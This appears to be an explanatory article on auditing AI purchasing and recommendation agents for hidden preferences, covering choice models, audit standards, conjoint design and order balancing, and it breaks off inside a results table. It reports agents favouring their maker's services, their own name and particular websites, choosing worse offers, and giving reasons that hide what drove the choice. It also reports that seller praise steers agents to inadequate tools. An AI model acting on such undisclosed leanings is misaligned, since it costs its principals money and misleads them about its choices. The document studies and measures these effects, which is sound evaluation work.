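# Measuring hidden systematic preferences of AI agents in resource allocation decisions

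## What a hidden preference is and how choices reveal it

AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose, rank or divide resources on someone's behalf, now choose products, suppliers, software tools, investments and recipients of aid. An agent may consistently prefer options with a feature that nobody asked it to favour, such as a particular vendor, a style of writing or a low level of risk, without mentioning that feature when it explains its choice. Since the 1920s, psychologists and economists have developed methods for inferring what people want from what they choose. Evaluators have begun to use these methods to detect and measure such preferences in AI agents.

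Suppose a company has an agent buy its cardboard boxes and tells it to get the best value. For each order, the agent sees one offer from a vendor called Alder and one from a vendor called Birch. The two offers match in price, quality and delivery date every time, and the agent picks Alder in 60 of 100 orders. Concluding that the agent prefers Alder would require several things to be true, none of which we can establish from this count alone.

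The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts, here the company. The menu is the set of options the agent sees in one decision, here the two offers. An attribute is a feature of an option, such as its price, its delivery date or the vendor's name. The choice probability of an option is the share of decisions in which the agent would pick it if the same menu were repeated indefinitely. The recorded share approaches this probability as repetitions increase, and in this sense *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) calls choice probabilities observable.

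An agent has a hidden preference when an attribute consistently affects its choices, even though the principal did not ask the agent to weigh that attribute and the agent does not disclose its effect. In the example, the attribute is the vendor's name.

### Other ways to reach 60 in 100

Luck could explain a 60 to 40 split. Language models usually draw their output at random from a range of possible continuations, so an agent can choose differently each time it sees the same menu. An agent with no leaning, choosing as if by coin toss, would produce a split of 60 to 40 or wider in about 6 of every 100 series of 100 choices, which is too often to dismiss luck. If the agent picked Alder 600 times in 1,000, we could rule out luck, but if every run used the same menu, the result would show a leaning on that menu only.

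More data reduce random error but not a position effect, which is a change in choice caused by where an option appears in the menu or which label it carries. Suppose the purchasing software lists Alder first in 75 of the 100 menus, and the agent chooses the first offer 70 percent of the time. On average, Alder would receive 52.5 orders from the menus where it is first and 7.5 from the rest, for a total of 60, even though the vendor's name had no effect on the agent's choices.

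Averaging can also hide a preference for position. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, tested how sellers' phrases such as "best-selling" sway AI shoppers. They warned that an agent that favours the first option will look indifferent once the evaluator balances the order, because its choices will average out at 50 percent. They still put the product with the phrase first in exactly half the trials, because otherwise the lean towards the first option would distort the estimate of the phrase's effect. They cautioned that balancing gives the agent's average behaviour when each order is equally common, not a preference free of position.

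An agent's preference may also be one the principal asked for. In the shopping experiments of *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 13 of 17 models significantly favoured the cheaper product in the basic condition, by 15 to 34 percentage points. This is a consistent effect of price, and a user who wants to save money would welcome it. If the company had told its agent to stay with Alder where possible, 60 choices in 100 would be rather low. The hard cases are those where the instructions leave a trade-off open, since no principal can spell out every trade-off in advance. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied such a case by measuring the default attitude to risk that a model brings to an investment choice when the instruction doesn't specify one.

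Finally, Alder's boxes may be better in some way that the evaluator did not record. This is probably the most troublesome possibility outside a laboratory, since real offers are never quite equal. The same problem arose in *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether 12 models favoured items from particular websites when searching the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. A higher selection rate for one site would not have shown a preference, because that site's items might fit the request better or appear higher in the results. The study therefore compared only items from different sites that met the same requirements, as judged by a separate model that saw no site names. It also rotated each list of results so that every item appeared once in every position.

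Every model still favoured some sites and avoided others in all three domains. Ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com, for example, while half avoided Expedia. Song and colleagues then paired items where one met one fewer requirement than the other, and looked at the cases where the agent selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the agents chose the worse item a median of 68 percent of the time across models and domains. That median fell to 2 percent when the sites were reversed.

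Even careful matching can miss differences that nobody recorded, so the more convincing evidence came from swapping the site labels while keeping the items' titles and content fixed. In every domain, every model chose the same content more often when it carried a favoured site's label. This ties the effect to the label itself, and an evaluator would need to show the same for Alder's name.

A vendor's name can carry real information, for instance about reliability, so an agent that favors a vendor by name is not necessarily making a mistake. Buecheler and colleagues likewise caution that their method measures the combined influence of the information in a seller's claim and its presentation, and does not by itself show an irrational bias. Choice data also cannot show whether the principal would object to that influence.

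### What the word "preference" claims

In ordinary speech, a preference is something a person has in mind. The entry on preferences in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2006) defines them as subjective comparative evaluations. In an audit, saying that an agent prefers Alder to Birch means only that it chooses as if it ranked Alder above Birch, and implies nothing about its inner experience. Utility also describes only choices, by assigning higher numbers to the options the agent chooses more often. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which tested which tasks 20 language models choose when they must then carry them out, similarly treats a preference as a stable disposition to choose.

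Economists have long argued over this thin reading. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. The proposal was very influential, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia most economists did not fully adopt it. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2012), call his kind of view behaviourism. They defend the opposing view, mentalism, which holds that preferences are real states that explain behaviour, much as electrons are real and explain instrument readings.

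An evaluator can leave that dispute open. But a record of past choices is useful to the company only if it predicts what the agent will choose from new menus, and that requires something in the agent to remain stable across menus. It need not resemble a wish, but the evaluator has to test whether it is stable.

### Two traditions for reading choices

Samuelson's proposal grew into the study of revealed preference, which tests whether a set of choices fits any stable ranking. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when a second basket was cheaper reveals that the first ranks higher. If the same shopper later buys the second basket when the first is cheaper, no stable ranking fits both purchases. Contradictions can also arise in longer loops through many baskets. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases fit some well-behaved utility function if and only if they contain no such contradictions,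 a result set out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024).

Without a further assumption, such as that more is better, any set of choices is consistent with indifference between all the options. The 100 box orders have this weakness because Alder and Birch always cost the same, so an indifferent agent could have placed the same orders. Only menus in which Alder costs more could help distinguish a preference for Alder from indifference.

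The central requirement in this tradition is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent that violates transitivity can lose its principal's money. If it will pay a small fee to trade A for C, C for B, and B for A, a trader can collect all three fees, return the agent to A, and repeat the cycle.

The other tradition, discrete choice, takes for granted that choices vary and estimates how much each attribute counts. It began in psychology, with Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959, and McFadden brought it into economics in the 1970s. Its core is the random utility model. Each option *i* has a utility made of a systematic part *V*, which depends on its attributes, and a random part *ε*, and the option with the highest total wins. The probability of choosing *i* is therefore

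$$P(i) = \Pr\left(V_i + \varepsilon_i \ge V_j + \varepsilon_j \ \text{ for every other option } j \text{ in the menu}\right).$$

In the simplest version, *V* is a weighted sum of the attributes, with one weight per dollar of price, one per day of delay, and one for the name Alder. A hidden preference for Alder is a nonzero weight on the name when the principal gave no reason for one. In the conditional logit, the most common form of the model, a 60–40 split between otherwise equal offers corresponds to a gap in *V* of about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 60/40). The size of this gap is hard to interpret without comparing it with the weight on price.

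Luce based his theory on the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which the conditional logit also assumes. Under IIA, the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options are added or removed. If the agent picks Alder over Birch at odds of three to two, those odds should not change when a third vendor is added. Both people and AI models often violate this assumption.

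The source of the random part is open to interpretation. According to *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Nobel committee's background paper, the psychologists took individual choice to be random in itself. McFadden treated each person's choice as determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about people and options. Language models have a third, more literal source of randomness. Buchanan and Foster show that when a model answers with a single token, the unit of text it produces, its procedure for drawing that token matches the random utility model exactly. The model's internal scores for the possible answers serve as *V*, and a setting called temperature determines the size of the random part.

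A share of choices such as 60 in 100 therefore depends on both the strength of the preference and the amount of noise. An agent whose score for Alder is 0.41 higher than its score for the alternative picks Alder 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. With the same scores, it picks Alder 69 percent of the time at a temperature of one half, and almost 100 percent near zero. The formula is exact only for one-token answers. If an agent searches and reasons at length before it buys, chance can enter at other points, and the formula is an approximation that may fit well or badly.

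Evaluators need both traditions, because a weight on Alder's name will predict little if it is estimated from choices that follow no stable ranking, and even perfect consistency does not show how much the name counts. Buchanan and Foster applied both approaches to 12 models choosing between investments. The models' rankings were transitive or very nearly so, and every model was risk-averse, to differing degrees. But the strength of a model's preference could change when an option moved to another place in the menu, or when the menu gained a third, plainly worse investment. "Preference" seems a fair word for what they found, at least where two options are not close to equal. That qualification matters here because Alder and Birch are exactly equal.

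### Why not ask the agent?

Asking the agent which vendor it favours or reading its reasons for each order is a poor way to detect a hidden preference, almost by definition, because a preference the agent disclosed would not be hidden. If the agent writes "best value" under every order for Alder when Birch's offer was just as good, that reason does not explain why it chose Alder.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they act on, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. How far the two diverge in models is still unsettled. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of their own traits with their behaviour in short scenarios and found no consistent relationship. For several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with lower behavioural scores. *Motivation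 in Large Language Models* (2026) did find a relationship. Models rated their motivation for various tasks and, in separate sessions, chose one of two tasks and carried it out. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. When its choice changed, its ratings of the two tasks did not differ significantly.

Part of this disagreement may come from how researchers ask the question. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models answer "no preference" when they stated their values brought those statements much closer to their forced choices. When models could also stay neutral in the concrete scenarios, many did so constantly, and the agreement vanished. The paper also points out that forced choices can't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one, indifference or uncertainty, because each is recorded as a single pick.

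So choices are imperfect evidence too, but the principal bears their consequences. The company pays for an order to Alder whatever the agent reports about itself. An agent's own account can suggest which attributes to test, but it cannot establish that the agent has no hidden preference, and an admission would still need checking against behaviour.

### The order of work

An evaluator auditing the box-buying agent would first write down what the company's instruction permits and which attributes should carry no weight. The evaluator must do this before looking at the agent's choices, or it will be tempting to pick whichever attribute gave the most striking result. The evaluator would then design menus in which the vendor's name varies separately from price, quality and position. Using the agent's choices on those menus, the evaluator would estimate how much the vendor's name affects them,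 preferably in money, and test whether the choices are consistent enough for the estimate to describe a preference.

The evaluator then checks whether position, wording, or something the name implies about the goods could explain the result. The last step is to test the audit itself, for example on an agent with a known leaning. Buchanan and Foster made such an agent by training chosen levels of risk aversion into an open model, and its later choices closely matched the targets. If an audit misses a leaning that was planted on purpose, then finding none in the agent that buys the boxes is only weak evidence that the agent has none.

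## Deciding which preferences count as unintended

An agent's choices can show that it favours an attribute, but not whether it should. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had AI agents choose one of eight products in a mock online store. They randomly varied the products' prices, ratings, tags and page positions, and used a conditional logit to estimate how much each affected the choice. The agents favoured higher ratings, as most shoppers would want, but they also favoured the top row of the page. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over any given alternative by about 3.4. Both effects are weights in the same equation, so we need a view of what the shopper wants before we can call either a fault.

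The evaluator therefore has to fix a standard first. Three are available, and they differ in how much the principal must spell out.

### Options equal on everything the principal named

The least demanding standard requires the principal only to say which attributes matter. The evaluator then builds sets of options that are equal on all of those attributes and balances the order in which the options appear. Any consistent preference the agent shows must then come from something the principal did not name.

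*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) applied this standard to skincare. Each menu held one real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine invented ones, all with the same rating, price, review count and ingredient description. An agent that gave no weight to names would recommend each product about 10 percent of the time. Instead, the three models tested (GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash) recommended the real brand.

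Under this standard, the evaluator can object only to a pattern of choices, not to any single one, because the agent has to pick something and every option is equally good by the principal's own account. The pattern doesn't show that the principal loses anything, since an agent might use the brand only to break ties and ignore it when another product costs a cent less. The shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* give some reason to expect this. Price affected the agents' choices much more when the products' ratings were equal, which suggests that the agents turned to weaker cues when a stronger one could not settle the choice. An effect measured on ties may therefore overstate the effect on ordinary sets of options.

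### An option better on every named attribute

If the principal also says which direction is better on each attribute, the evaluator can build menus with one correct answer. In each menu, one option is at least as good as each of the others on every attribute the principal named, and strictly better on at least one. Choosing any other option is an error, so the evaluator can identify errors in individual choices.

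Allouah and colleagues tested models on listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o failed to choose it in 71.7 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7 percent, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. When one product was 1 percent cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63 percent of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and failure rates were already falling with each release.

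Failures also became less common as the gaps in price or rating grew, which is what we would expect from simple inattention. Errors are evidence of a hidden preference only if they depend on a suspect attribute, for example if the agent accepts the worse offer more often from Alder than from Birch. The website tests by Song and colleagues showed this kind of asymmetry.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence that an agent lacks an unintended preference than failing is that it has one. An agent that would pay up to 1 percent more for Alder's name will choose correctly on every menu where Birch is 5 percent cheaper. To catch it, the evaluator needs menus where one option is only slightly better.

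### A full scoring rule

The most demanding standard requires the principal to say how much each attribute is worth. Suppose Alder offers boxes for $104 in two days and Birch offers the same boxes for $100 in three. If the company counts each day of waiting as a $3 cost, Birch's offer is better, at $109 to Alder's $110. If it counts each day as $5, Alder's is better, at $114 to Birch's $115.

With a rule like this, every menu without a tie has a right answer, and the evaluator can calculate how much worse each wrong choice is. The evaluator can also catch an agent that gives too much weight to an attribute it was supposed to consider, such as speed, which neither of the other standards allows. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026) shows how to recover the agent's weights. In that study, an agent chose between pairs of simulated ways to run an emergency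 department, each with two outcomes. The ratio of the two fitted coefficients gave the agent's implied weight, and a separate term accounted for presentation order. An evaluator could compare such a ratio with the one in the principal's rule.

A mismatch could still mean that the agent is bad at the task. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and Li, 2025) addresses this by giving each model two versions of a decision. One has several conflicting objectives, and a "litmus score" measures how the model trades them off. The other has a single well-specified objective, and a "competency score" measures how well the model pursues it. If an agent does badly even with one clear objective, its departures from a scoring rule are weak evidence of what it prefers.

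The bigger difficulty is that few principals have such a rule, and an agent scored against a rule that leaves out reliability will lose points for choices the company would have approved. Writing everything into the agent's instructions can also hurt its performance. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models performed worse when one prompt specified every requirement, because they have a limited ability to follow long, complex instructions. The evaluator could keep the full rule for scoring and give the agent a shorter version, but it would be unfair to fault the agent for ignoring a rate it was never given.

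### When the principal leaves the trade-off open

Most real instructions are closer to "get the best value" than to a formula. The agent must still choose, so it will apply some default, as the models in Buchanan and Foster's study applied their own attitude to risk. Allouah and colleagues told the agents in their main experiments to "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person". Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25 percent of the time. The instruction gives no basis for calling either figure wrong.

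The default may also be unintended. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) questioned 102 models about 42 product categories in autumn 2026. Models typically answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common answer changed in this way in 26 categories. Parikh also examined three open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. Their picks shifted by 11 to 24 percentage points during preference optimization, a stage in which a model learns which of two answers is better, although the training data for that stage contained almost no brand comparisons.

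A model's default choices may change when the model is updated. *What Prompts Don't Say* found that models often guess unstated requirements correctly, but inconsistently, and that this behaviour is more likely to degrade after an update. Allouah and colleagues saw a similar change when Gemini 2.5 Flash moved from its preview version to the official release. Its purchases shifted substantially between products, and it went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A company using the model to make purchases would have a new purchasing policy even though its instructions were the same.

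When a trade-off is open, an evaluator can measure the agent's default and report it, leaving the judgement to the principal. It often helps to ask the principal for a range as well. A company may not know exactly what a day is worth but be quite sure that it is worth between $1 and $20, and an agent that acts outside that range is making a mistake.

Since a brand can be a reasonable sign of quality, the company also has to decide whether the agent may rely on brand. That decision is easier if the offers include more direct evidence of quality, such as each vendor's record of damaged deliveries.

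### Learning what the principal wants

All of this relies on principals being able to describe their wishes. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested how well people do that in *Should I State or Should I Show?* In an online experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. Later they made 13 new choices themselves. One agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, saw only a person's written instructions, and another saw only the person's first 13 choices. Ellis and Huang counted how often each agent predicted the new choices.

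An agent given no information about the person was right 65 percent of the time. Written instructions raised accuracy by six points, to 71 percent, and past choices raised it by nine, to 74 percent. Two past choices from the harder problems were enough to match the written instructions. Results with GPT-5.4 were similar.

Written instructions can apparently carry the information, but people struggle to write good ones. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices, accuracy rose to 73 percent, which is not significantly different from the accuracy of using the choices directly. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56 percent handed their decisions to the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than guessing. When agents were given both the choices and the written instructions and the two pointed to different answers, Claude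 followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time.

For an audit, this suggests checking the company's written instruction against a few past orders where the decision was close. But the finding may not fully carry over to procurement, which is more complex than lotteries, and past orders may reflect a habit the company would like to drop, such as a buyer's loyalty to a friend at Alder. Even the better method was wrong about a quarter of the time, so one choice that the company's history would not predict is poor evidence of a hidden preference.

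### Which attributes to suspect

An evaluator cannot test every attribute, so it makes sense to start with those that could benefit someone other than the principal, such as whether an option comes from the agent's own provider. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 programming tasks that needed an outside service, such as file storage or speech recognition, which several cloud providers offer in comparable form. They tested ten models with ties to Google, Amazon, IBM, Alibaba, or OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and used three models without such ties (DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast) as controls.

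The controls are needed because any model may choose a popular service often. For each task, the study took the share of a model's code that used its own provider's services and subtracted the controls' share for the same provider:

$$\text{bias} = p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{controls}}.$$

Six of the ten models showed a significant positive bias when they wrote code from a prompt. It was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 18.8 percentage points, followed by Amazon's Nova Pro at 12.2 and GPT-5.4 Mini at 7.9. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not consistently reduce the bias.

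The bias was mostly larger when the models worked as agents to build a ten-file project, reaching 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.8 for Nova Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias changed from negative to 16.3 points. Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used Google in the first file, Google's average share in four later files was 90.3 percent, although the tasks in those files did not depend on the first choice. An evaluator who tests only single answers could therefore badly underestimate an agent's bias over a long job.

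This is close to the equal-options standard, but Catal and colleagues acknowledge that the services differ in popularity, maturity and function, and that the controls only partly remove these differences. They also warn against reading the results as evidence of intent or of worse code. Parikh's results show that models do not always favour their own provider. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92 percent of their answers about AI assistants, while other labs' models did so in 15 percent. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other labs' models did. An evaluator would therefore have to test provider ties separately for each kind of purchase.

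Sellers have an interest too, and they write much of what an agent reads. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) studied agents that choose software tools from a directory. Each trial showed two listings built from the same text, and the model had to call one tool. Some listings included uncheckable praise, such as "a world-class weather forecast tool", and others included a verifiable specification, such as the resolution of the forecast. Every trial ran in both orders because agents chose the first of two identical listings about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

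Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share by 44 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. For nano, a verifiable specification added 28 points, about as much as a single superlative. An exploratory comparison of five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found an effect in the same direction in all five. The main results cover two small models, and Wang calls these results provisional until independent raters have checked that the praise contains no factual claims.

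Where both tools could do the job, these results show only a preference. Wang also ran trials in which the praised tool could not do the job, for instance because it could email only 3 people when the user needed to reach 120. With numeric limits like this, praise raised the rate at which nano chose the inadequate tool from 16 to 51 percent, and raised mini's rate from 0 to 21 percent. Those choices are errors, since the user's request rules them out. Praise never led either model to choose a tool that lacked the required region or language, so the risk seems to arise when the agent has to compare a tool's limit with what the user needs.

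Presenting the limits as separate fields with no sales text raised nano's correct choices from 49 to 88 percent. Warnings had much less effect. Telling models in the system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before its task) that some tools were commercial partners noticeably changed the choices of only one model in five. Forbidding an attribute gives the evaluator a standard to judge by, but it may not change what the agent does.

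The agent's own name and maker also belong on the list. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) reported 72 experiments on eight models. In the basic task, a model had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word in a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. When tested through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names on 87 to 98 percent of the words.

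The effect disappeared when the researchers accessed GPT-4o through the API, with no system prompt identifying the model. It returned when they added one line to tell the model it was ChatGPT, and reversed almost completely when they told it that it was Gemini. The preference for the maker's company followed the assigned identity in the same way.

Word association is very different from purchasing, so Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot, each linked in some way to one model. The models gave higher ratings to the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests. The differences were small, often under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and the models rated options one at a time instead of choosing between them. It is hard to say how many purchases such differences would change.

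Newer models may favour themselves less. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 did so less when it could reason more, largely because it more often pointed out the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option. A purchasing agent that declined to judge an affiliated vendor could deprive it of orders it deserved, which is also a distortion. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models rate a transcript more highly when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the results, the effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

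Some preferences suspected of being unintended benefit nobody in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), for example, found that models share a preference for text written by language models, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

### An audit brief for the box-buying agent

The company told its agent to get the best value. Before running any tests, the evaluator asks the purchasing manager what that means. The manager says the boxes must hold 20 kilograms and arrive within seven days, and that speed matters "a bit". In the past, the company has paid $3 extra to receive an order a day sooner, but has refused to pay $6. The evaluator and the manager therefore agree that a day is worth between $3 and $6, and they add this range to the agent's instructions.

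They also decide to show each vendor's rate of damaged deliveries in every offer. With that information available, the manager sees no reason for the agent to consider the vendor's name and forbids it from doing so.

| Status | Attributes | How the evaluator treats an effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Holds 20 kg; arrives within seven days | Choosing an offer that fails when another passes is an error, whatever the cause |
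| Permitted | Price; delivery date; rate of damaged deliveries | Expected, but an error if the agent values a day outside the $3 to $6 range |
| Forbidden | Vendor's name; place in the list; praise without checkable content; vendor's ties to the agent's maker | A breach, even between otherwise equal offers |
| Principal silent | Recycled content; vendor's size and location; spreading orders across vendors | Reported to the company with its size, but not counted as a breach |

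If the agent steadily favours recycled boxes without saying so, as in the last row, it has a hidden preference in the sense used here, but the company may be happy with it. The evaluator reports the preference, and the company can then permit or forbid it in the next version of the brief. General instructions don't settle such cases. Under the model instruction in *Loyal Agents* (2026), for instance, an agent must serve the user's stated goals and never break a stated requirement, which gives no guidance on recycled content if the user has not mentioned it.

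The brief also records the model version and the exact system prompt, since changing either can alter the agent's preferences. The evaluator dates the brief before running the first test.

Now suppose Alder offers boxes for $412 in four days and Birch offers them for $400 in five, with equal damage rates. Alder charges $12 more for delivery a day sooner, which is worth at most $6, so Birch is the right choice anywhere in the agreed range. An agent that picks Alder costs the company between $6 and $9.

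If Alder's price drops to $404, the brief no longer determines which offer the agent should take, because $4 for a day lies inside the range. The evaluator can still test whether the name affects the choice by swapping the names between the two offers. Say the agent takes the faster offer in 70 of 100 runs when it carries Alder's name and in 45 of 100 when it carries Birch's, with the order balanced in both sets. That 25-point difference is too large to attribute to chance. The company has no view on whether faster or cheaper is better here, but it did forbid the agent to consider the name.

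## Designing the choice tasks

Once the brief is settled, the evaluator of the box-buying agent can build menus in which the vendor's name varies independently of everything else. The company's past orders can't replace these menus, because Alder may have quoted low prices in the months when the company bought most of its boxes.

Market researchers face the same problem with people and solve it with conjoint analysis. In its usual modern form, respondents choose repeatedly between options described by several attributes. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), which presents software for such surveys, notes that these tasks resemble real purchases more closely than rating tasks do. An evaluator can run the same kind of survey on an agent.

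### Attributes, levels and random assignment

The evaluator lists the attributes and gives each a few possible values, called levels. For the boxes, the price could be $400, $404, $408 or $412, delivery could take four, five or six days, and the damage rate could be 1 or 2 percent. The boxes either contain recycled material or don't, and the vendor is Alder or Birch.

A computer then draws the levels of each offer at random, using probabilities fixed in advance. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that this randomization lets a researcher estimate the effect of each attribute. Alder's name will appear about equally often with every price, delivery time and damage rate, so none of those can explain a consistent lead for Alder.

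*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) applied this method to a language model that recommends hotels. It used invented hotels with random attributes, so changes in the recommendations could be traced to the attributes. The study tested only the last step, in which the model picks from a given list, so its results don't cover how an assistant finds hotels.

The study also generated every menu before collecting its main data and recorded a cryptographic hash of the design, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. This gives evaluators an easy way to prove that nobody adjusted the menus after seeing the results.

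Testing only two price levels would show whether price affects an agent's choices, but not how the effect changes with the size of the price gap. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, the agents' preference for the cheaper product levelled off once that product was clearly cheaper. An evaluator who tested only a large gap and assumed the effect was proportional to the gap would therefore underestimate the effect of a small one.

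### Choosing which menus to show

A full factorial design covers every combination of levels. For the boxes, it contains 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 offers, which form 4,560 pairs. One more attribute with three levels would raise that to 41,328 pairs, so evaluators usually show only some of the pairs.

A random sample of pairs is often good enough. A D-optimal design is a more efficient selection, chosen so that the estimated effects of all the attributes are as precise as possible when taken together. Suppose only price and speed matter. For each menu, let *x* be the amount by which the first offer is dearer than the second and *y* the amount by which it is faster, both scaled to run from −1 to 1. The D-optimal design is the set of menus with the highest value of

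$$\overline{x^2}\;\overline{y^2} - \left(\overline{xy}\right)^2,$$

where a bar means the average over all menus. If the faster offer is always dearer by the same amount, every menu is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The value is then zero, and no amount of data can show whether the agent is responding to price or speed. If all four combinations of 1 and −1 appear equally often, the value is 1, its maximum. The formula therefore favours menus with large differences in each attribute and little correlation between them.

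Half of the menus in that ideal design have an obvious answer, because one offer is both cheaper and faster. Buchanan and Foster left such menus out when they estimated attitudes to risk, and varied the size of the trade-off instead. For the boxes, getting an order one day sooner might cost $2 in one menu and $8 in another. Buchanan and Foster combined 17 levels of return with 10 levels of risk, which gave 170 possible investments and 14,365 pairs. An algorithm selected 680 menus from these pairs for the open models by repeatedly adding whichever pair most improved the design. Separately, they used menus with an obvious answer to check that the models responded sensibly to the numbers.

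### Placing menus near indifference

A small leaning is easiest to see when the agent is otherwise indifferent between two offers, choosing each half the time. Suppose Alder's name adds 0.41 to an offer's utility in the conditional logit. The name would raise the agent's chance of choosing that offer from 50 to 60 percent, but if the chance were already 95 percent, it would rise only to 96.6 percent, and the evaluator would probably miss the change.

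Buchanan and Foster give the general rule that the information one answer provides about the weights is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the agent chooses a given option. This is 0.25 at 50 percent and less than 0.05 at 95 percent, so an answer from the lopsided menu provides about a fifth as much information.

The evaluator first needs to run a small pilot to find the point of indifference. For the boxes, the pilot could offer delivery one day sooner for $0 to $12 extra, with the vendors' names assigned at random. If the agent takes the faster offer about 90 percent of the time at $1 extra, half the time at $5 and 10 percent of the time at $9, most of the menus in the main experiment should have a price gap of around $5.

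Some menus should still lie further out, since near-ties can overstate how much Alder's name matters in ordinary purchases.

### Mirrored and rotated orders

Position effects distort results most when the options are nearly tied. Buchanan and Foster included menus in which both options were the same investment, so any preference had to come from the label or its position. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each chose one label almost every time.

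The remedy is to show every two-option menu a second time with the order reversed. The natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the first offer, called the log-odds, then contains the position effect in both versions, while the effect of the name changes sign. Half the difference between the two leaves only the name:

$$\text{effect of Alder's name} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g_{\text{Alder first}} - g_{\text{Birch first}}\right),$$

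where *g* is the log-odds of choosing whichever offer comes first. Suppose coming first is worth 0.85 and Alder's name is worth 0.41. Then *g* is 1.26 when Alder is first and 0.44 when Birch is first, and half the difference is 0.41, as it should be.

Averaging the shares gives a slightly different answer. The agent picks Alder 78 percent of the time when it comes first and 39 percent when it comes second, which averages to about 58.5 percent, compared with 60 percent without the position effect. If coming first added 4 to the log-odds instead of 0.85, the average would drop to 50.7 percent, and an evaluator who looked only at shares would probably see no preference. An evaluator can avoid this problem with open models by reading the scores directly, but must estimate the log-odds from repeated answers with closed models, which is hard when the agent almost always picks the first offer.

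Mirroring therefore removes the bias from position, but position sensitivity still makes preferences harder to measure. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), which asked models which of two attributes an AI assistant should improve, counted a pair as a tie when the two orders gave different winners. The paper notes that these ties pull a position-sensitive model's scores towards 50 percent and widen their margins of error.

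People show position effects too. In a survey of preferences about AI regulation, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that respondents chose the first of two proposals 55.8 percent of the time. This did not change the estimated effects of the proposals' attributes, because every attribute level appeared equally often in both positions. With three or more options, the same balance can be achieved by rotating the list so that each option appears once in each position.

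### Price, ratings, order and nudges in an online shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* applies these ideas to realistic web pages. Its experiments used ABxLab, a tool that intercepts each page and edits it before the agent sees it. The evaluator can change a price or add a sentence without building a new online shop.

In each trial, an agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of products, each from the same category and with similar prices and ratings. They tested ten nudges, which are short phrases meant to influence a choice, such as "This product is a best seller!" Each nudge appeared on the first product, on the second or on neither, giving 1,500 combinations. The researchers ran more than 80,000 trials across 17 models and several versions of the experiment.

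For comparison, 30 people recruited online each made 50 choices from the same combinations. The table shows the change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points, for four of the models and for people.

| | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
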